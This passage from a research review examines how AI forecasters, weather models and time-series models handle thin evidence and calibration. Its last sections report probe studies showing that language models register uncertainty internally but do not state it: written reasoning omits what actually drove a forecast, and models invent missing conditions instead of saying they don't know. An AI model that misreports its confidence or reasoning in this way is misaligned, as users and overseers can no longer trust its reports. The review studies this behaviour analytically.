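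The filter did select questions on which news helped more. Reading the 20 highest-scoring articles improved a model's Brier score by 0.084 on the main set and by 0.018 on the other 43 questions. But the article scores depend on the actual outcome, so the filter favours questions on which some of the news pointed the right way, and is more likely to exclude a well-covered event that surprised everyone. Confident forecasts will therefore tend to look better justified on the main set than they would in ordinary use. The 43 rejected questions would be useful for testing whether models become less confident when the news is unhelpful, but Tao and colleagues compare only Brier scores on them.

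Even on the main set, ordinary retrieval often made forecasts worse. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.243 without articles. With 10 or 20 articles chosen by any of seven retrieval models, it scored between 0.272 and 0.303, worse than if it had always said 50%. Agents that chose their own searches often did better. GPT-4.1, for example, improved from 0.216 to 0.184 with one of the two retrieval models that Tao and colleagues gave the agents. The news may therefore contain enough information to support a forecast even when a model fails to find the useful articles or gives them the wrong weight.

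### Forecasts without access to news

Benchmarks contain few obscure questions, so the closest substitute is a test that withholds the news. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. The models received only each question and its resolution rules. They had no search tool and could not have learned the outcomes in training.

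Nel reports expected calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and that only Claude beat a constant forecast of the base rate. But the scoring of the other four models appears to contain a mistake. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a confidence below 50% only once. It almost certainly reported confidence in its own answer instead. The scoring would then treat a "no" with 95% confidence as a 95% forecast of "yes". DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen show the same mismatch less often, and Claude shows hardly any.

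A comparison between each model's average confidence in its own answers and its accuracy avoids this problem.

| Model | Average confidence | Answers that were right | Wrong when confidence exceeded 90% | Published calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 69% | 21% | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 64% | 15% | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79% | 67% | 31% | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 65% | 28% | 0.395 |
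| Qwen3-235B | 82% | 66% | 32% | 0.297 |

All five models were still overconfident, by 5 to 16 percentage points on average. When they were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. A rough recalculation from the paper's tables gives GPT-5.2 a Brier score of about 0.25 instead of the published 0.433. Always giving the base rate would score 0.24. Nel also concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration, but this conclusion rests largely on GPT-5.2's published scores.

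Claude's results also show why accuracy alone can mislead. It got only 4 of 11 cryptocurrency questions right, and Nel lists this among its weakest categories. But its Brier score there was 0.240, which suggests that most of its probabilities were close to 50%, as they should be if the prices were hard to predict. On questions about whether someone would mention a particular word or topic, Claude got 10 of 19 right, but its Brier score was 0.357, so it must have been confidently wrong on several. These samples are tiny, but the pattern would fit a model that lowers its confidence when predicting prices but does so less reliably on other questions where it lacks information.

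No model in Nel's test had access to news, so the test cannot show whether more evidence would have raised confidence. In *Forecast-Dojo*, twelve models forecast the same events with and without research tools, which allows that comparison. Most of its questions have several possible outcomes, and its Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them. The scores therefore run from 0 to 2 and are not comparable with those above. The table gives the six models whose developers state a knowledge cutoff. The events took place between March and May 2026.

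| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Top choice right without tools | Brier score without tools | Brier score with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | June 2024 | 32% | 0.896 | 0.699 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | 35% | 0.762 | 0.603 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 41% | 0.708 | 0.586 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 44% | 0.698 | 0.564 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 40% | 0.725 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | 47% | 0.650 | 0.554 |
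| Equal chance for every outcome | – | 23% | 0.771 | 0.771 |

Any model can score 0.771 by giving every outcome an equal chance. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b did worse, scoring 0.896. Its top choice was right more often than a random guess, but it put far too much probability on the outcomes it favoured. Nemotron 3 Super, DeepSeek-V3.2 and, by a small margin, Kimi K2.5 also scored worse than 0.771.

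The models with more recent knowledge generally did better, and all five proprietary models scored better than a forecast that gives every outcome the same probability. These results could reflect better judgment about missing information, or only greater knowledge. A calibration error for each condition would help separate these explanations. The benchmark's software can calculate one, but the published results do not include it. The instructions may also have encouraged bold forecasts by warning against a "reflexive uniform split" between outcomes, although they also told models to move only slightly on weak evidence.

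### Forecasts early in a question's life

Evidence usually accumulates as an event approaches, so early forecasts can also stand in for forecasts made with little data. In *Forecast-Dojo*, models with research tools but no memory of earlier forecasts improved from an average score of 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third (lower is better). Without tools, the average stayed near 0.769. The market price's score improved more, from 0.597 to 0.438.

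The improvement also depended on how much news had appeared since the previous forecast, which the benchmark estimated from notes that the other models kept. The average score improved by 0.007 from one date to the next when little news had appeared, and by 0.071 when a lot had. The agents therefore made good use of new evidence. But a forecaster that was equally confident at every stage could also improve this way, just because its answers were right more often towards the end. To find out whether models recognised how little they knew at the start, researchers would have to compare confidence with accuracy at each stage.

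*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five dates, from just after each market opened to just before it closed. Each model forecast with and without web search and never saw the market price. The paper reports Brier skill scores relative to that price, so a positive score means the model beat the market.

With search, four models beat the market just after it opened. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest skill score, 0.167. By the last date, every model was far behind the market, and Claude's score had fallen to −0.829. The models also did best when the market price was within 10 points of 50%, where seven of the ten beat the market. None did when the price was below 10% or above 90%.

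A skill score depends on the market's accuracy as well as the model's, so these results don't necessarily mean that models cope well with thin evidence. Suppose the market's Brier score was 0.24 at the start and 0.06 at the end. Claude's skill scores would then imply Brier scores of 0.20 and 0.11. Its forecasts would have become much more accurate, but its skill score would have fallen sharply because the market improved even more. Lee and colleagues do not report the Brier scores themselves, so we cannot tell from their results whether the models improved.

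The same problem affects the comparison between uncertain and settled markets. Suppose the market price matches the true chance in both cases. If that chance is 50%, a forecast of 60% has an expected skill score of −0.04. If it is 5%, a forecast of 15% has an expected skill score of −0.21, which is about five times worse even though both forecasts are off by 10 percentage points.

A forecaster that recognises its ignorance and forecasts cautiously can still get a negative skill score. In this dataset, 27% of markets resolved "yes", so a model that knew nothing about a particular market could reasonably forecast 27%. If other people had learned that the event was unlikely and had correctly brought the price down to 5%, the model's expected skill score on that market would be about −1, because it lacked their information.

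On uncertain markets, by contrast, a forecaster needs information that the price doesn't reflect to earn a high skill score. Claude's skill score was 0.301 when the price was near 50%. If the market scored about 0.25 there, Claude scored about 0.17, so it must often have been right with forecasts much further from 50% than the market's. This suggests that Claude had useful information, so it doesn't show what Claude does when it has none.

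Search improved every model's overall skill score, but it made the score worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. Three of the six were at the first date, when the news may have contained little of use, and the others were at the second, third and fourth. Search helped all ten models on economic questions but made seven worse on politics. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on politics without search, with a skill score of −0.005, but its score fell to −0.484 with search. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and each subject has only 30 markets, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

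An agent that recognises thin evidence might keep searching when its first results are poor, so the number of searches is a possible sign of this recognition. Claude's skill score was −0.811 when it searched one to three times, 0.109 with four to seven searches and −0.115 with 13 or more. Claude may have stopped after a few searches because the answer seemed clear, and small errors produce very negative skill scores on markets with clear answers. The low score after few searches therefore does not show that Claude stopped too early.

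Letting an agent search again seems to help. Alur and colleagues compared their agents with an older design, used by Halawi and colleagues in 2024, in which the model writes a few queries at the start and forecasts from whatever they return. With the better of two search services, the Brier score was 0.114 for the agents and 0.117 for the older design, compared with 0.123 without search. A failed first search is therefore weak evidence that no information exists, and an agent should often try again before it falls back on the base rate.

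Tests on past events can also make thin evidence look richer than it was, because a search for old news can return a page updated after the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained leaked information of this kind. This had almost no effect on their overall score, but a single leak could matter more on an obscure question, where the page containing it might be the only relevant result.

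### Models that are too cautious

Some evidence suggests that models make the opposite mistake. Alur and colleagues argue that models hedge too much, for example by giving 95% when the outcome is already certain. To correct this, their system pushes each forecast away from 50% by multiplying its log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by the square root of 3. This changes 60% to 67% and 80% to 92%, while 50% stays the same. They report that the correction improved the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108 on 498 ForecastBench questions.

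Such a correction also improved the superforecasters' scores on the same questions, so the AI system's gain does not show that hedging is specific to language models. The superforecasters' best multiplier was 1.72, almost exactly the square root of 3. Each AI forecast was the average of ten runs, and each superforecaster forecast was the median of about eight people's predictions. Combining predictions tends to pull the result towards the middle, because one confident forecaster may know something the others do not. Some of the apparent caution may therefore come from combining them.

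The benefit also depends on how well documented the questions are. In the 200-question example, this correction would raise the model's confidence from 80% to 92% on every answer. Its Brier score would improve from 0.07 to 0.05 on the well-documented questions but worsen from 0.25 to 0.30 on the data-poor ones. A developer who tested the correction on a benchmark with few data-poor questions would see only the improvement.

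Alur and colleagues' system became far too overconfident when it lost access to search. In August 2025 they ran it on markets that were still open, so the outcomes could not have leaked. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, while the market price scored 0.111. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so the forecasts without search were much too far from 50%. If the system still applied its correction for hedging in this test, the correction would have pushed them even further from 50%.

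Sixty-four markets are a small sample, but the gap is very large, and much larger than on ForecastBench, where removing search raised the score only from 0.114 to 0.123. Many ForecastBench questions are about regularly published figures, which a model can forecast fairly well from general knowledge and past patterns. A market about to close is more likely to depend on recent news. The same system can thus be slightly too cautious when it has good evidence and much too confident when it lacks recent news, so a single correction applied to every forecast cannot fix both errors.

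### Commercial agents and forecasts of ranges

Commercial forecasting agents must answer whatever their customers ask, including obscure questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a typical agent as a leading general-purpose model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. One company founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such a profit would suggest skill at finding mispriced markets, but a trader can ignore any market it does not understand. If an agent bets on 20 of 1,000 markets, its profit is little evidence of how well it forecasts the other 980. It may have skipped them because it knew too little or because it agreed with the price.

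An agent may not have that option when a customer asks it a question. Alexander asked one agent about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Few past projects are comparable, and the outcome may not be known for years. A record of profitable short-term bets is a poor guide to how confident the agent should be in such a forecast.

A planned change to ForecastBench could provide better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that it would add quantile questions in autumn 2026. These ask for values instead of the probability of an event. For example, a forecaster might give two figures for next month's unemployment rate, one that the rate has a 10% chance of falling below and one that it has a 90% chance of falling below. The range between them should contain the actual rate 80% of the time.

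Researchers could then check whether an AI system gives wider ranges when it has fewer past figures. Volatile series call for wide ranges even with long records, so a fair test would compare series that vary by similar amounts but have records of different lengths. A system that recognised its lack of information would give wider ranges for the shorter records, and those ranges would still contain about 80% of the outcomes.

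## Weather and time-series models with few past cases

The effect of having little evidence is easier to study in numerical forecasters than in language models, because researchers can count the similar cases in a weather model's training data, or retrain the model without them.

### How ensembles and ranges express doubt

A weather ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, for the same place and time. If 5 of 50 members predict a temperature above 35°C tomorrow, the ensemble gives that event a 10% chance. The members' standard deviation, called the spread, measures the forecast's uncertainty. A quantile forecast gives a range directly. With a 90% range, there is a 5% chance that the outcome falls below the range and a 5% chance that it falls above.

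One check is whether 90% ranges contain 90% of outcomes. Statisticians also call this coverage, but it is unrelated to the share of questions a system answers. For an ensemble, the check is where the outcome ranks among the members. If a 50-member ensemble is well calibrated, the outcome is equally likely to land in any of the 51 positions below, between or above the members, so it should exceed all of them about 2% of the time. If outcomes fall outside the members' range too often at both ends, the spread is too small.

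A model that gave the same range every day could pass that check without showing which days' forecasts were less reliable, so researchers also test whether errors are larger when the spread is larger. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) sorts forecasts into ten groups by spread. For AI models trained to give probabilities, the typical error ten days ahead was 9 to 14 times as large in the group with the most spread as in the group with the least. These ensembles clearly identify harder cases. But the groups mix places from all over the world, and some places are always harder to predict than others, so spread could track error without responding to how many similar cases were in the model's training data.

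### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by removing strong storms from a model's training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The model, FourCastNet, predicts the world's weather six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast further. From its training data for 1979 to 2015, the team removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this excluded nearly all Category 3 to 5 storms, along with a quarter of the data. The team also trained a control version on the same amount of data, with the strong storms included.

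The team then forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. For each storm, they ran five separately trained copies of the model from 51 slightly different starting states, for 255 forecasts in total. With the full training data, almost all the forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 showed pressure dropping below 970 hPa. When the strong storms were left out of training, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly regaining strength, with pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days.

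The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began after a storm had already passed the 988 hPa threshold, the version trained without strong storms predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths in the training data. The control version did about as well as the full one, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the error. The version without strong storms also forecast ordinary weather and storm tracks as well as the others did. A user would have had good scores and a plausible forecast of a moderate storm, with what Sun and colleagues call "no signal" that anything was wrong.

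FourCastNet produces a single value for each quantity, so it can't show how uncertain a forecast is. Models like this usually learn to minimise squared error, which makes them predict the average outcome. A storm equally likely to reach 950 or 990 hPa gets a forecast of 970, and so does a storm certain to reach 970. Running the model from many starting states produces a spread of forecasts, but that spread measures sensitivity to the starting state. The five copies of the model had all learned from the same incomplete record, so their agreement didn't show that their forecasts were reliable. The size of the spread also depended partly on the team's decision to shrink the usual differences between starting states to a tenth of their size. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model trained to give probabilities would have produced a wider range, although Sun and colleagues expect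 such models to have the same trouble predicting unseen storms.

Two more versions were trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Both did much better than the version trained without any strong storms. They predicted that all the tested storms in the missing basin would intensify, and many of the forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of 13 storms, the version without strong Western Pacific storms did about as well as the full model. Storms outside the tropics can have pressures just as low, but they did not help because different physical processes drive them. The number of relevant past cases was therefore larger than the number of local storms but smaller than the number of low-pressure cases.

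### Record-breaking heat

A new local record is a less extreme test, since similar weather may have occurred elsewhere. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that AI models that predict a single value did worse on records than a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models' errors grew as the weather went further past the old record.

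*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that this pattern would appear even if an AI model predicted the average perfectly. Suppose a temperature forecast of 38°C, with a standard deviation of 2°C, is exactly right for a set of days. The days that turn out hotter than 40°C will average 41.1°C, or 3.1°C above the forecast, and those hotter than 42°C will average 42.7°C, or 4.7°C above it. The shortfall grows only because the researcher picked the hottest days. A fairer test would measure how much probability the forecast gave to a record beforehand.

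Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, applied that test to two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, using temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles predicted about 3% to 6% more heat records than occurred, while ECMWF's ensemble predicted about a third too few. The spread of the AI ensembles generally matched their errors, both when the spread was narrow and when it was wide, but WeatherGen's spread was slightly too small on the forecasts where that spread was widest.

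Between 9% and 21% of records were hotter than every AI member, compared with 39% to 45% for ECMWF's ensemble. The 2% benchmark does not apply here, because these cases were selected for being hot. Measured against weather stations, the figures were 50% to 52% for the AI ensembles and 62% to 63% for ECMWF's. Part of the increase may be because a station can be hotter than the average for its grid square.

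Van Velthoven and colleagues studied heat that exceeded the old records by a wider margin. The table covers two-day-ahead forecasts of heat that broke the record by at least two standard deviations, calculated from that month's highest temperatures in past years.

| Ensemble | Predicted frequency divided by actual frequency |
|---|---|
| ArchesWeatherGen | 0.64 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.68 |
| U-Cast | 2.22 |
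| GenCast-mini | 2.52 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 8.31 |

All four AI ensembles scored better than ECMWF's, but extreme heat occurred in only 28 cases, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. WeatherNext 2 scored better because it assigned less probability to extreme heat that never occurred. In the 28 cases where it did occur, the model's error was 18% larger than ECMWF's. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but these scores are weak evidence that the model can predict unprecedented heat.

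ECMWF's ensemble predicted too few records in one study and far too many in the other. The studies looked at records of different depths and used different datasets to establish what had happened. Wessel and colleagues found about 796,000 record-breaking cases in one of these datasets and 623,000 in the other, but only 317,000 appeared in both. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that AI and physics-based models provide similar information about extremes, and that their ranking depends largely on how heavily a score penalises false alarms and misses.

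### Tropical cyclones

Good calibration on heat does not carry over to cyclone winds. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested WeatherNext 2 (FGN in the paper) on storms from 2025. The model predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But the actual winds too often fell outside the range of its forecasts, especially above it, so the range was too narrow and too low. GenCast, another AI ensemble, had the same problem.

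The study included only storms that eventually reached hurricane strength, which would make even an ideal ensemble's forecasts look somewhat low. That can't be the whole explanation, because ECMWF's ensemble forecast the same storms and had too much spread. The cause may also be inaccurate records rather than too few of them. The AI models' winds resembled those in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather used to train them, which underestimates the peak winds of cyclones.

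Rapid intensification, the sudden strengthening of a storm, is rarer still. *TCBench* (2026) reports how often models gave it at least a 30% chance before it happened. GenCast did so for 6% of these events, and two physics-based ensembles did so for fewer than 1%. FNV3, a Google DeepMind cyclone model, did so for 49%. A model can miss these events without being overconfident. Rapid intensification occurred in about 8% of GenCast's cases, so a model that always forecast this base rate would never have reached 30%. When GenCast gave at least 30%, the storm intensified rapidly 36% of the time, which is consistent with a cautious forecaster that has little information.

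Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, built an ensemble, Pangu-Bayes, that separates uncertainty about the weather from uncertainty due to the model's limited training data. The overall spread of forecasts does not show how much comes from each. Pangu-Bayes combines eight versions of a model with six variations of the weather, for 48 members. The average variance within each version measures uncertainty about the weather, and the variance between the versions' average forecasts measures uncertainty about the model, with the two adding up to the total variance.

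In principle, doubt about the model should rise for unfamiliar storms, but Hu and colleagues examined whether varying the weather or varying the model gave better forecasts. In 69 of 88 cyclones, varying the weather predicted the track better for at least one starting time. That standard is easy to meet, since a storm with five independent starting times would meet it 97% of the time if each comparison were a coin flip. In the cases they examined most closely, varying the model usually produced a wider range of tracks but less accurate ones.

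### Ranges based on past errors

Conformal prediction uses a forecaster's past errors to set the width of a range around its forecast, and it works with any model. Suppose a model has forecast a town's electricity demand on nine days, with errors of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12 megawatts. If tomorrow is like those days, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It has a one-in-ten chance of being the largest, so a range of 12 megawatts either side of the forecast has a 90% chance of containing the actual demand. With 19 past errors, the second largest would set the width of the 90% range.

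With only eight past errors, the method cannot give a finite range with a 90% guarantee, because there is a one-in-nine chance that the next error will exceed all eight. With nine it can, but the guarantee holds only on average, because some sets of nine days happen to contain unusually small errors. A range based on nine errors has a 13% chance of containing less than 80% of future outcomes. With 99 errors, that chance is below 1%.

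Like the limits on error rates that Salem and colleagues tested, the guarantee holds on average and can fail for one group. If 50 of 1,000 days are stormy, a range could contain the outcome on 885 of the 950 ordinary days but only 15 of the stormy ones. It would reach 90% overall while failing on 70% of stormy days. A separate range for storms would fix this, but it would need at least nine forecast errors from past storms, which may not be available.

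The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, because the day being forecast doesn't resemble the past days used to set the width. If the errors follow a bell curve and a heatwave doubles their typical size, a 90% range will contain only 59% of outcomes. The basic method applies the same width to every forecast, so its ranges give no sign of the problem. More elaborate versions widen the range for difficult cases, but this requires a way to recognise those cases first.

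Pretrained time-series models learn from large collections of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Their forecast ranges may be reliable for the series they learned from but not for a new one, and a short history makes this hard to check. Suppose a model's 90% ranges really contain only 75% of outcomes. If a user compared them with 12 independent outcomes, they would still capture at least 10 about 39% of the time, so the user could easily mistake overconfident ranges for sound ones.

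### Declining difficult forecasts

A time-series model can also decline to forecast when its error is predicted to be large. In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict when a forecaster would do badly. The second model uses only the shape of the recent figures, such as their trend and variability, to estimate how the next error will rank among the errors for that series. The system declines to make the forecasts whose errors are predicted to rank highest.

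The table shows the average error on monthly tourism forecasts that remained after some were declined. The second model was trained on a different collection of data and then on earlier tourism data. One alternative used recent errors to set the width of each forecast's range, an approach inspired by conformal prediction, and declined the forecasts with the widest ranges. The last row shows the best possible result, which comes from declining the forecasts that turned out to have the largest errors.

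| Method | None declined | 5% declined | 20% declined | 40% declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 0.288 | 0.278 | 0.249 | 0.215 |
| Widest ranges | 0.288 | 0.287 | 0.304 | 0.325 |
| Perfect hindsight | 0.288 | 0.259 | 0.214 | 0.172 |

The percentages are targets, because the team set the thresholds on earlier data. Declining to forecast where the ranges were widest raised the average error, so the wide ranges often belonged to the better forecasts. The second model reduced the error by about a quarter at the 40% target. On a smaller collection of quarterly figures, it cut the error from 0.143 to 0.042.

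This is good evidence that a system can pick out difficult moments within a series. It is weaker evidence that a system can recognize when it has too little data, because the system ranks each error against others from the same series. Every series has a most difficult tenth, whether it covers three years or 20, so the ranking can't show that all forecasts for the shorter series deserve more doubt. Inácio and colleagues also warn that the method may be less reliable for collections of shorter series.

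In *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting*, Xie and Alsinglawi (2026) test a system that learns which variables usually move together, such as the readings from one electricity transformer, and declines forecasts in which those variables drift apart. The benefit depended heavily on the forecasting model. On one set of transformer readings, keeping only the half of the forecasts that looked safest lowered PatchTST's error from 0.257 to 0.195 but raised TimesNet's from 0.263 to 0.331. For these tests, Xie and Alsinglawi chose the threshold for declining forecasts using the test data itself. When they instead set it on earlier data, as a real user would have to, the system sometimes declined every forecast.

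## What models register internally but do not report

When a language model gives 90% confidence on a question with little available data, its internal state may be the same as it would be for a well-documented question, which would mean the model hasn't registered the lack of information. Alternatively, its internal state may differ, but its stated confidence doesn't reflect the difference. Developers could recover the missing signal by reading the model's internal state only in the second case.

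### Probes

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers without changing the model. To train a probe, researchers have the model answer thousands of questions, record its activations, and mark each answer right or wrong. The probe learns to predict the mark from the activations. On a new question, it estimates the probability that the model's answer is right. Researchers can then compare this estimate with the model's stated confidence.

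Studies of probes usually report calibration error and AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged.

Probes need access to activations, which outside researchers rarely have for commercial models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from openly available models, many of them small, and may not hold for the leading systems.

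### A forecasting model's stated confidence

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, applied probes to forecasting. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained further for forecasting. The questions ask for a short answer, such as the stadium that will host a match, and usually come with five news articles. The model gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right. The team also trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

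The authors work for Eternis and for Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire's AI agent ran the experiments, and the authors reviewed them. Both companies therefore have an interest in the results.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
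| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probes were much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. Eternis-Forecaster's answers were right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was about 93%, and 44% of the time when it was about 75%. Sarfati and colleagues attribute this overconfidence more to poor self-reporting than to poor self-knowledge.

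The figures for Eternis-Forecaster don't establish that the model registers more than it reports. The probe was no better than the model's stated confidence at ranking good forecasts above bad ones. It was better calibrated, but the team had fitted it to thousands of outcomes and left the stated confidence uncorrected. A simple table that replaced a stated 93% with 70% and 75% with 44% might have improved calibration just as much. In a separate test on mathematics problems, the team did correct the stated confidence of a model trained for calibration, and the corrected confidence had a slightly lower error (0.125) than the probe (0.143).

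The GLM results are stronger evidence of unreported information because the probes also ranked answers better. Part of that advantage could come from the models' written reasoning, which was included in the probes' input and sometimes revealed the answer or its probability. After the team removed such cases, the probe for GLM-4.5-Air still led by 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.15). For GLM-4.7-Flash, the lead fell to about 0.06, and the interval included zero.

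### Removing articles one at a time

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether Eternis-Forecaster's written reasoning reflects the evidence behind its forecasts. They took 354 questions that came with articles, removed one article at a time, and averaged the stated probability over three answers to each version. The probability moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of the 1,303 comparisons. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated answers to the original prompt.

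Someone who reads only the reasoning could therefore miss an article's influence. But some of the 107 cases may be noise. If the stated probability varied between repeated answers with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 22% of comparisons would show a shift of more than 5 points by chance, compared with the 35% observed. The measure of reasoning was also crude. It compared words and character sequences, so it could miss a change to one decisive sentence.

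The probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in about 79% of the 107 cases, which is why Sarfati and colleagues describe the probe as a lie detector. However, the model did report the change in its confidence through the stated probability, though its written explanation did not reflect it.

The 23% figure counts shifts in either direction, so it doesn't show whether confidence falls as articles are removed, which is the important result for data-poor questions. The team also prepared a version of each prompt with no articles, but the paper reports no separate result for it. The nearest substitute is a separate set of sports questions that came without articles. On those, the calibration error was 0.089 for the stated confidence and 0.064 for the probe. The stated confidence was about as well calibrated as on the main test, but the sports questions differed in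 subject as well as in evidence.

### Answers largely settled before reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues tested how much written reasoning changes a forecast by inserting an empty block of reasoning into the responses of a 32-billion-parameter Eternis model, which forced it to answer at once. The immediate answer matched the most common answer after full reasoning for 67% of questions on the main test, and for 64% and 56% on two sets of questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage. Average confidence on each question was also similar with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test).

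The model has already processed the articles when it begins to reason, so early confidence is not a fault in itself. But the result suggests that longer reasoning seldom corrects a forecast that starts out wrong. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test and corrected only 4% of wrong immediate answers.

The team then measured how widely the model's immediate answers spread by taking the eight most probable, rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculating the entropy. This measure uses the model's internal probabilities, so it doesn't require asking the question repeatedly, as van Buuren's response entropy does.

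| Spread of early answers | Right immediately | Right after reasoning | Prompt contained the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third of questions | 54% | 56% | 16% |
| Middle third | 35% | 39% | – |
| Highest third | 9% | 13% | 5% |

Sarfati and colleagues propose that the model answer immediately when the spread is low, reason when it is moderate, and search for more articles when it is high. They tested only early answering, where a rule based on the spread and related signals cut the generated text by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

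The case for using the spread to trigger a search is plausible but incomplete. A high spread clearly marks forecasts that are likely to be wrong, but it doesn't show that a helpful article exists. An open race between eight well-covered candidates should also produce a high spread. The groups also differed little in evidence. Each third had about 100 questions, and the correct answer appeared in roughly 16 prompts in the lowest-spread third and 5 in the highest, so most low-spread prompts lacked it too. After reasoning, the model was still wrong on 44% of the low-spread questions, none of which would trigger a search under the proposed rule. These wrong answers resemble those in van Buuren's experiment on questions where a model kept repeating one wrong answer.

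### Unsolvable mathematics problems

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found a clearer gap between internal signals and behaviour. They gave five reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, mathematics problems that lacked a necessary condition or had some other flaw. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved. The models did so on only 17% to 54% of 284 such problems. In some of the other responses, the model invented the missing condition and solved the resulting problem. In others, it kept reasoning until it reached the length limit, sometimes after writing that information was missing.

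Liu and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 pairs of problems, each with one solvable and one unsolvable problem. By the end of the models' reasoning, most probes identified the unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they interrupted the reasoning and asked why the problem was unsolvable, models that would otherwise have failed to abstain often gave a correct explanation.

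The probe was also used to trigger a warning that the problem might lack information. This raised the share of correct abstentions to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by no more than 2.5 percentage points. One alternative triggered the same warning whenever the model gave "I don't know" as an interim answer. For one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised abstention from 21% to 42%, compared with 74% for the probe, so the probe picked up a signal that was missing from the interim answers.

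The probe may have detected something a reader could also see, because it read activations from reasoning that often discussed the missing condition. The unsolvable problems were also edited versions of solvable ones, and a probe may detect signs of the editing. Still, the models could often explain the flaw when asked directly, just as the models Aggarwal tested could usually label a price question unpredictable when told to judge that first. This is good evidence that models fail to report gaps they can recognize, at least when the problem's own wording reveals the gap.

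### What stated confidence measures

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) offers one explanation for such failures. Four models answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning and stated their confidence. Later, each model decided whether to show its answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The stated confidence usually predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

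The probability that a model assigned to its chosen option predicted correctness better than its stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. In two Gemma models, Kumaran also found that activations recorded just after the answer varied in largely separate directions for correctness and for the later decision. A model can therefore carry some information about whether it is right and still state a confidence that mostly reflects how ready it is to stand by its answer.

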